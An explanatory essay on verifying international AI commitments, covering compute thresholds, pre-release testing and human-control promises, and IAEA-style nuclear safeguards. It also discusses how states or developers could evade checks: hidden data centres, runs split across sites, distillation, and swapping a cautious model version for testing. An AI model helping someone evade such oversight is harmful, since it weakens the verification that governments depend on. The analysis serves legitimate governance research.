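# Audits and Reporting as Ways to Verify International AI Commitments

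## What verification means and which AI commitments exist

Since 2023, states and companies have promised to test powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models before release, publish safety plans, keep AI consistent with human rights and tell one another about serious incidents. Verification is any process by which the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. Arms-control treaties have depended on it for decades, but verifying AI commitments is new. Regulators do most of today's checking, applying European or American law for the benefit of their own public.

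A government may learn that a developer in another country has released a powerful model and claims to have tested beforehand whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The government must decide whether to believe the claim. It may have a report that the company published. The company's home regulator may hold a fuller file, and an outside firm may have examined the tests. Officials can also try the model themselves once it is on the market, but they would learn little from this about what the developer did before release and nothing about the models it keeps in-house. Almost all the useful evidence comes from abroad, so verification depends heavily on whether one country can use a report or audit made under another's law as evidence.

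Governments have begun to discuss this kind of testing. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that ahead of a November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would not show whether anyone followed those practices.

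### The basic terms

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes two roles. The verifier checks the conduct of the inspected party, a state or company that the paper calls the Prover. In the example above, the foreign government is the verifier and the developer is the inspected party, although in an agreement between states the developer's home government would usually have to answer for the developer's conduct. A state can study satellite images of a foreign data centre without the other side's cooperation, but it generally needs that cooperation to learn what the computers inside are calculating. Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral methods are of limited use for rules about computation.

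Cooperative checking usually starts from a declaration, which is a checkable statement by the inspected party of what it has, does or plans. A developer might declare, "We ran these four tests on this model in March, with these results." A statement like "We take safety seriously" doesn't qualify, because it contains nothing to check. The verifier then has to establish whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what it says is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. If the developer reported its four tests accurately but omitted a fifth that went badly, or a second model that it never tested, the declaration would be correct but incomplete. Completeness is normally harder to establish, because the verifier must look for something that nobody has pointed to.

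In an audit, an outside party checks a system or organisation against stated claims or standards. An auditor might read an AI developer's test logs, interview its staff and compare what they did with the company's published safety plan. An evaluation is narrower and tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, for example with a set of virology questions. Auditors may use evaluations, but they can also examine things that no test of the model would reveal, such as who in the company can overrule a bad result.

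Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that small changes in the wording of evaluation questions can alter a model's score considerably, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability worth testing for. They cite a 2024 statement by the UK's AI Security Institute that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. They also report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them will not necessarily enable a novice to build a weapon. In the opening example, a foreign government could therefore be certain that the developer ran its tests and still not know whether the model is dangerous.

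Many AI rules apply only to large models, and lawmakers measure size by compute, the computing resources that go into training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

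6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a duty or ban applies. As Scholefield and colleagues recount, the European Union's AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a special class for systemic risk, while a 2023 US executive order required reports only above 10²⁶. The model in the calculation would have exceeded the European threshold but not the American one. Laws use such thresholds to identify frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The thresholds are a rough filter because, although more compute tends to bring more capability, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed number goes out of date.

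### Monitoring and enforcement

Verification is easy to confuse with monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring means collecting information, while verification means comparing that information with a commitment and judging whether the commitment was kept. A regulator that receives a developer's incident notices every month and files them is monitoring. If an official compares the notices with press accounts and concludes that the developer concealed an accident, that is verification, and fining the developer is enforcement.

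Under domestic law, one authority often both assesses the evidence and responds to a breach. Between states there is usually no higher authority, so each government has to assess the evidence itself and decide, alone or with allies, how to respond. Verification is still useful where enforcement is weak. Harack and colleagues compare the position of states to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides would both gain from cooperating but fail to because neither can rely on the other. Reliable information about the other side's conduct can make possible a deal that neither would otherwise risk.

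### What states and companies have promised

Scholefield and colleagues observed in early 2025 that many international AI initiatives relied on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. That still fairly describes most of them.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Zhipu AI of Beijing, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Signatories also agreed to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, and to share more sensitive details with trusted parties such as their home governments. A foreign government therefore sees only the public version unless the company or its home government shares more.

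The Hiroshima code of conduct, which is a few months older, is also voluntary. The G7 group of industrialised democracies issued it in October 2023 as guidance for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a questionnaire in which developers can describe how they apply the code, but the answers are self-reported.

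The only treaty in this group is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The parties must keep activities during an AI system's life consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16, the provision closest to the case of the untrusted test, obliges each party to adopt measures that require, "where appropriate", the testing of AI systems before first use. But Article 3 excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A powerful model that a company uses only in its own laboratory could therefore easily fall outside the treaty.

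The Convention relies on self-reporting to check compliance. Under Article 24, each party must report within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and private actors. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, which is made up of the parties' own representatives and also decides the reports' format. The Council of Europe describes the Conference on its website as the body that determines how far parties are implementing the provisions. Under Article 23, the Conference can make recommendations, exchange information, hold public hearings and help to settle disputes amicably, but neither that article nor Article 24 gives it a right to enter a site, question a company or examine a model.

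None of these mechanisms is operating yet. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified the Convention, and so formally agreed to be bound by it, on 15 May 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that the Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. In treaty law a party is normally a state or organisation for which the treaty is already in force, so the two-year period has not started even for the EU.

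Portfolio.hu draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the Convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far mainly a way for governments to signal support. Signature has some legal effect, because signatories must not act to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. But a verifier would learn very little from seeing a state meet this low standard.

The United States and China have the least detailed texts of all, although their developers matter most. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they announced a formal dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two official versions, both printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation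 On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Both provide for an exchange of views and a channel, but neither mentions declarations, inspections or any other way to check what the other side reports. Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to notify.

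A further understanding followed in November, when Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This may be the most important promise on the list, and it is probably the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues rate how far states could verify different kinds of agreement, now and after five years of serious preparation. The rating for rules on computation in data centres rises from "no" to "yes", while the rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons, the nearest match to the November understanding, rises only from "very limited" to "limited". These ratings are expert judgements, and the "yes" for data centres assumes that states have built and installed special hardware.

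Political support for deeper verification is uncertain. After the September summit, Trump ruled out sharing American AI with China, telling reporters "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules on AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Days later, Shih, Song and colleagues argued in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. They added that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

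| Commitment | Who makes it | Legal force | Checking it provides for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | Companies that signed | Voluntary | Companies publish their own frameworks; more detail may go to home governments |
| Hiroshima code of conduct (G7, 2023) | Developers that choose to follow it | Voluntary | Companies' own answers to an OECD questionnaire |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | States and the EU, on ratification | Binding once in force; not in force in October 2026 | Self-reports to a Conference of the Parties |
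| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The two governments | Political understanding | None stated |
| US-China understanding on military decisions (November 2026) | The two governments | Political understanding, as Bessent described it | None stated |

None of these commitments has an inspectorate, meaning a permanent staff with the right to visit developers, read their records or test their models on behalf of the other parties.

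### Why European and Californian law matter

The EU AI Act and California's law on frontier AI matter because they contain legal duties to report, an authority that receives the reports, and penalties, all of which the international texts lack. Neither law is a treaty or is meant to reassure foreign governments.

Under the AI Act, every developer of general-purpose models that wants to operate in the EU's single market must document technical details for regulators. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reports that the European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers, that a panel of 60 independent experts helps it assess the risks of models, and that companies that break the rules face fines set as a percentage of their worldwide turnover. Because American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe must also answer to a European regulator, EU governments can partly avoid relying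 on foreign tests they don't trust. When the EU ratified the Convention, it declared that it would use the Act to apply the treaty's principles to private companies. If the Convention enters into force, much of the EU's report to other parties will therefore describe how European regulators enforced the Act.

California matters because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Its governor vetoed a first frontier AI bill in 2024, and a narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to a state authority, which makes some of the Seoul promises enforceable against the companies it covers.

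A foreign government that relies on such laws is taking a risk, because the country that made them can change them without consulting anyone. President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order, which required reporting above 10²⁶ FLOP, on his first day back in office in January 2025. Any foreign government that had relied on those reports would have had no legal grounds to complain.

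## Turning a commitment into a claim that can be checked

An inspector could do little to verify most promises states and companies have made about AI, because nobody has settled what would count as breaking them. Shih and colleagues describe the missing step as turning governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims". To do this, negotiators have to specify the actor, the activity, the unit of measurement, the threshold, the period, the evidence and the tolerated error.

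A speed limit has all seven. It applies to a driver (the actor) driving on a particular road (the activity). The unit is kilometres per hour, the threshold is 50, and the period is every moment on that road. The evidence is a radar reading, and police often ignore a small excess because the radar is imprecise. If any one of these were missing, the driver and the police could argue indefinitely about whether there was an offence.

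With AI, much of the difficulty lies in deciding what evidence to use and how much error to tolerate. Most of the evidence today comes from developers' reports about themselves, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. It lists other sources, including audit trails that are hard to falsify, records produced by the hardware, and protected whistleblowers. None of these gives certainty, so governments must decide how much doubt to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate rather than technical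 calculations.

How hard a commitment is to check also depends on its subject. "No undeclared training run above 10²⁶ operations" is easier to check than "dangerous capabilities are tested before release", which is easier to check than "humans keep control of the system".

### A limit on undeclared training runs

Daley examines a version of the training rule in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and allow them to be monitored. The actors are laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters, which each government would bind through its own law.

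The activity is hard to define because developers use computation for many things besides adjusting the model. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. A developer that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100. It need not count safety tests, failed experiments whose results it discards, or the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation). Two governments with different lists of what counts could honestly reach different totals for the same run.

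With the unit settled, the threshold becomes a matter of arithmetic. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give the formula:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × duration × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the common 16-bit number format, so at 40% utilisation it sustains 4 × 10¹⁴. The work needed to reach the threshold is then

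10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

On 100,000 chips, a number that the company xAI had in one cluster by July 2024, this takes 29 days. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%, which changes the result considerably:

| Utilisation | Operations per second per chip | Chip-days for 10²⁶ operations | Days on 100,000 chips |
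|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 5.8 million | 58 |
| 30% | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.9 million | 39 |
| 40% | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.9 million | 29 |
| 50% | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 million | 23 |
| 60% | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 million | 19 |

A verifier who counted 100,000 chips and knew that they had trained one model for 29 days could conclude only that the run used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The number format also matters, because chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. With 8-bit numbers, the same cluster could cross the threshold in about two weeks.

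The verifier can narrow the range by making a second estimate from the model's parameters and training tokens. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two when some inputs are guesses. They recommend that regulators require both estimates so that they can question large gaps. But developers guard the size of their models and datasets more closely than their chip counts.

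Some error will remain, and the parties have to agree how much to allow. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. With that margin, a developer could report 8 × 10²⁵ operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁶. To be sure of learning about every run above 10²⁶, the parties would have to require developers to declare any run they estimate at about 7.7 × 10²⁵ or more.

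The count has to cover the model's whole training history, or a developer could stay under the limit by spreading the work over several months. Declarations also have to arrive early enough to be useful. Erben and colleagues think developers can be confident of crossing a threshold only in the last weeks before the main run, when they commit the chips. If a verifier then needs two months to notice an undeclared run, the model will already be finished and, as Daley points out, may have been copied.

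A checkable version of the promise might therefore read: "Each party will ensure that companies under its jurisdiction declare, at least seven days before the start, any training run they expect to exceed 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations, counted by the agreed rules over the model's whole history. Companies will keep chip logs for inspection. The monitoring system should have a 90% chance of detecting an undeclared run above 10²⁶ operations within ten days of its start." The 90% and ten-day figures are invented for illustration, and negotiators would probably spend most of their time on them.

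### Four things the verifier has to establish

Even this long sentence doesn't specify where the verifier should look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four subgoals. The first two concern declared computing work, and the other two concern undeclared work.

1. Declared work is what the developer says it is. If a company declares that a cluster spent March training a weather model, the cluster did not spend March training a chatbot.
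2. Declared work has the required properties. An honest declaration can still reveal a violation, such as a run above a ban's limit or a model that failed a compulsory test.
3. Known data centres are fully accounted for. The declared jobs add up to everything that the chips could have done, with no large block of missing time.
4. No data centres are hidden. There is no secret cluster, and no large collection of scattered chips working together.

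If all four hold, every large use of AI chips complies with the rule. Baker and colleagues limit this reasoning to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, because smaller jobs could fall within the margin of error.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to get caught, so the chance of catching it is about the chance of detection on that route. Suppose a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A careful cheat would then use a hidden data centre and have about a 30% chance of being caught, and better logs at the declared sites would not raise that chance.

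A developer could also combine routes, doing 6 × 10²⁵ operations in unrecorded hours at a known site and another 6 × 10²⁵ at a hidden one. The total would break the limit although neither part exceeds it. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit. Dividing a run among many sites causes a similar problem. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each together have as many chips as the cluster in the calculation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small sites.

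### A promise to test before release

The commitment "Dangerous capabilities are tested before release" has all of these problems, because a verifier can't check whether a model was tested without knowing that it exists. It also lacks an agreed unit, since a test score changes with the wording of the questions, while a computing operation is the same in Beijing and California.

A commitment to test before release also leaves open who must act and when. Technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that China's binding duties depend on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Some security assessments may apply before launch. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed that in the United States an independent evaluator work inside the laboratory, with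 continuing access while the model is in training. Officials from both countries could sign the same sentence about testing before release while one side meant a check shortly before a public launch and the other meant months of access.

The sentence also sets no threshold, so a developer that ran the tests, got alarming results and released the model anyway would have met the commitment. Baker and colleagues give a stricter example, in which a developer whose tests reveal unmanageable risk must reduce that risk, and show through further tests that it has done so, before large-scale deployment. Someone then has to decide which results count as unmanageable.

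Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties in checking another country's evaluations: making sure that the test uses the right model, that neither side's secrets leak, and that the test measures what it should. A developer could, for example, submit a cautious version of a model for testing and release another. One remedy is to show that the code and weights (the model's internal numbers) are the same in testing and in use. But developers update their models constantly, so the parties must also decide how much change requires a new test. Baker and colleagues suggest testing each time training compute or benchmark performance rises by a set amount.

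A checkable version might be: "Before anyone outside the company can use a model, an evaluator accepted by both parties will run the agreed biology and cyberattack tests on the exact version to be released. The company will withhold any version that scores above the agreed limit, and will repeat the tests whenever further training adds 10% to the model's compute." A verifier could check most of that, though a low score would not mean the model is safe.

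### A promise to keep humans in control

Governments have already made promises of the form "humans keep control of the system". The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* recounts that in Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The actors and the activity are fairly clear, but the commitment has no unit of control, no threshold, and no description of what a violation would look like from outside.

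Harack and colleagues call an agreement verifiable in theory if keeping or breaking it would produce evidence that could, in principle, reach the verifier. Promises about intentions or beliefs fail this test, although they may help to build norms. A commitment to human "control" is partly a claim about what happens in someone's mind. An officer who weighs a computer's recommendation before approving it is in control and one who approves every recommendation is not, but both leave the same signature in the log.

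Negotiators can replace the word with requirements that leave evidence. They could require a named person to authorise each use of force, a record of every authorisation, and a stop command that halts the system within five seconds. An inspector could test the stop command and read the log. If the log showed one officer approving 200 recommendations an hour, or one every 18 seconds, the inspector would have good reason to doubt that the officer was deciding anything. The parties would still have to agree on a minimum time per decision, and no minimum could guarantee that the officer exercised judgement.

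The period is also much harder to cover. A verifier can examine the records of a training run or a test after it ends, but control has to last as long as the system is in use and hold for every copy. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring all copies of a deployed model is difficult, because the verifier must know about every place where the model runs. They see more promise in security strong enough to keep the weights inside one closely watched data centre. That might suit a commercial model, but it would not work for software that an army installs on thousands of vehicles.

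### Which agreements states could verify

Harack and colleagues gave six ratings, including those for rules on data centres and weapons. All six rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can divide training among distant sites with little loss of efficiency.

| Type of agreement | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
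| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources | Work together towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Apply rules to the computations inside | No | Yes |
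| Regulate weapons | Apply rules to AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Transfers are politically possible only if the sending state finds the risk of misuse tolerable. Pooling does well because a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses their contributions. Preparation would help rules on data centres the most, since chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and fit with monitoring equipment. The limit on training runs and most of the testing promise belong in this row.

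Commitments about weapons are the hardest to verify, for technical and political reasons that reinforce each other. Weapons move, so inspectors cannot monitor them as they would a data center. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses. The model inside a weapon may therefore fall below any threshold based on large amounts of compute. The verifier would then have to examine the weapon itself or its software, which could show an adversary how to defeat it. Five years of engineering can reduce the technical difficulty, but armies are unlikely to become much more willing to let a rival inspect their weapons.

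The ratings measure only whether states could detect a violation, not how much good a rule would do. The agreements that are easiest to verify may require very little of the parties.

### When compliance does not bring safety

A state can also follow a rule perfectly, and prove it, while the danger that led to the rule grows. Baker and colleagues warn that limits on operations or test scores may not capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities. Compute thresholds are the clearest case. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations because training a model that can help design a biological weapon takes that many today, and that better algorithms halve the requirement every year. After three years, a developer would need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, which the 100,000 chips in the earlier calculation could perform in under four days. The developer would not have to declare the training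 run, and a verifier with perfect instruments would correctly report full compliance.

Developers can also get around the compute threshold without better algorithms. Under the Commission's counting rules, a very large model's training compute does not count toward a small model distilled from it, although the small model may acquire much of the large one's ability. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new capabilities by using more computation when they answer questions, without a new training run.

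Erben and colleagues show that whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If regulators want to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold must fall as algorithms improve. If they want to examine only the most advanced models, it must rise, because the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold each year between 2018 and 2024. Erben and colleagues favour examining the ten to twenty most advanced models, and recommended raising the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because the lower figure would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk. A fixed threshold can therefore miss an efficiently trained new model that has the dangerous ability, while still requiring paperwork for a low-risk older one.

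Treating the threshold as a source of early warning seems more realistic for an agreement between rivals. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading, and think verification should help governments understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build them. The threshold would still have to be updated as the technology changes. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the European threshold twice a year, which a single regulator could manage. Under a treaty, each change would normally need the consent of both governments, including the one whose developers benefit from keeping the threshold unchanged.

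## How arms-control treaties check compliance

Arms-control negotiators have dealt with questions of evidence and error since the 1950s, and most treaties that provide for checking follow similar steps. A state declares what it has. Inspectors visit some of the declared sites, compare their own measurements with the declaration, and ask the state to explain any discrepancy. If the state can't explain it, a political body decides whether the state has broken its obligations and may refer the breach to the UN Security Council. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses every step in its nuclear safeguards, which consist of accounting and inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has little beyond declarations, and even those are voluntary in practice.

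### Accounting for nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The five (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) offer some civilian facilities for inspection, but safeguards do not cover their arsenals. In June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. Regional bodies, including the agency through which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other, share some of the work.

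In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) describes how the accounts work. A state first declares its whole stock of nuclear material and the design of its facilities. It then reports every change in the stock, normally within a month or two. From time to time the operator of each facility counts and measures everything on site, and the state reports the balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

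Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel opens the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and closes with 127 kg. That leaves 120 + 800 − 790 − 127 = 3 kg unaccounted for. Inspectors can count sealed fuel rods in a store, so any missing rod would warrant an investigation. In a plant that handles liquids and powders, some difference is normal because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes.

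The IAEA judges whether a difference matters by comparing it with two numbers. The first is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The second is the expected error of the balance, about 1% for this type of plant. On 800 kg that is 8 kg, so measurement error could easily explain the missing 3 kg.

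The same error could hide a bomb's worth of plutonium. If inspectors investigated only differences of more than twice the expected error, or 16 kg, they would investigate a state that took 8 kg only about one time in six. The state would not have to falsify its books, because it could record the loss and attribute it to measurement error. The IAEA therefore supplements the accounts with seals and cameras, and it can continuously inspect plants that have large amounts of plutonium.

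A state can also keep its books balanced by removing nuclear material and continuing to list it. Reports alone offer some protection, because the IAEA compares each state's reported exports with the imports that other states report. But if the state's records show the material still at the plant, no other state's report will contradict them, so inspectors have to open the container and measure what is inside.

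The timing of inspections depends on how fast a state could turn its material into bomb components. The IAEA estimates this would take seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore must check separated plutonium much more often than fresh reactor fuel.

### How many containers to measure

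Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so the IAEA calculates how many items they must sample. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the aim is to find at least one falsified item if the state has falsified enough of them to obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material. One falsified item is enough to show that the declaration is false and to justify a wider search.

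Suppose a store holds N containers, of which the state has falsified d, and inspectors measure n at random. Each falsified container escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b, the accepted chance of missing them all, and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

For 1,000 containers, ten falsified containers and an accepted 10% chance of failure, b^(1/d) is 0.1^(1/10), or 0.794. The inspectors need 1,000 × (1 − 0.794), or 206 checks after rounding up. The formula is a close approximation, since the exact chance that 206 checks miss all ten is 9.8%. If the state has falsified only one container, inspectors must measure 900.

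The number d depends on how much plutonium each container holds. To obtain 8 kg, a state must empty ten containers if each holds 0.8 kg, but only one if each holds 8 kg. The table shows the formula's results for a store of 1,000 containers at the three detection levels that the IAEA commonly sets.

| Falsified containers | Checks for a 90% chance of detection | For a 50% chance | For a 20% chance |
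|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 500 | 200 |
| 2 | 684 | 293 | 106 |
| 5 | 370 | 130 | 44 |
| 10 | 206 | 67 | 23 |
| 100 | 23 | 7 | 3 |

In the bottom row, the state takes a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 containers instead of emptying ten. Inspectors need to sample only 23 containers, but every measurement must be precise enough to detect a 10% shortfall. In practice, they combine quick radiation checks on many items with slower, more accurate analysis of a few.

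The formula also assumes that the missing material stays missing while the inspectors are there. A state might borrow material from another plant to fill the gap for a few days, so the IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once. At fuel factories it can also inspect at random and at short notice. Operators there use a secure electronic mailbox to send daily records of what they receive, process and ship, which makes it harder to rewrite the accounts once they learn that inspectors are coming.

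### Iraq and the search for undeclared material

Inspectors who sample items from a list can check only whether those items are as declared. Iraq had accepted safeguards, and during the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared reactor fuel in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at secret sites elsewhere to enrich uranium for a bomb.

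The safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material in Iraq, declared or not, but in routine inspections the IAEA had access only to agreed points in declared facilities and to the operators' records. Its inspectors could work next to an undeclared laboratory for years with no right to enter it, unless they had grounds to request a special inspection.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to a uranium enrichment programme in July, and the IAEA's board found that the country had violated its safeguards agreement.

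Two years later, the IAEA began a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the measures needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a text that each state can adopt alongside its safeguards agreement. A state with a protocol must declare its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel, its manufacture of certain equipment, and every building on its nuclear sites, in addition to its nuclear material.

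The protocol also gives inspectors wider access, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send them to laboratories, which can identify uranium or plutonium in particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Inspectors may therefore still be able to tell what people did in a room after it has been cleaned. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the IAEA also uses satellite images to check states' information and plan its visits.

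The IAEA checks the longer declarations by looking for inconsistencies rather than trying to verify every statement, which the protocol forbids it to do mechanically. If a state reports no enrichment but has bought equipment suitable for it, inspectors can ask why and request access to the relevant location.

The IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use if its analysts have found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material anywhere in that state. This "broader conclusion" is the strongest assurance the IAEA gives, though it still rests on an absence of evidence. According to a June 2026 statement by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, 75 states had this conclusion, and the IAEA was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. The IAEA can say much less about whether declarations are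 complete in states without a protocol.

At the other extreme, some states with very little nuclear material still use an old exemption, under which they need not file an initial inventory or accept inspections. Most of these states probably have nothing to hide, but the IAEA does not draw a safeguards conclusion for them because their annual reports on imports and exports provide too little evidence.

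### When a state cannot explain a discrepancy

Most discrepancies have innocent causes, such as a typing error or a badly calibrated scale, so the IAEA first asks the state to explain them. If a large difference remains, the state blocks access, or someone has tampered with a camera, the IAEA treats the matter as a possible anomaly, meaning that the state may have diverted material or that inspectors may be unable to reach a conclusion. It can then seek a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine access points.

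North Korea's case went through the whole sequence in about a year. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. Swipe samples and waste analysis indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, and the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council. Inspectors had detected a false declaration about grams of plutonium, but other governments could not agree on a response that would end the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

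Iran's case has taken much longer. For years the IAEA investigated traces of uranium at sites that Iran had not declared, and on 12 June 2025 its board found the country in non-compliance. Israel began attacking Iran the next day, and the IAEA then stopped its verification work there (IAEA, 2025). The board referred the finding to the Security Council only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto action by the Council.

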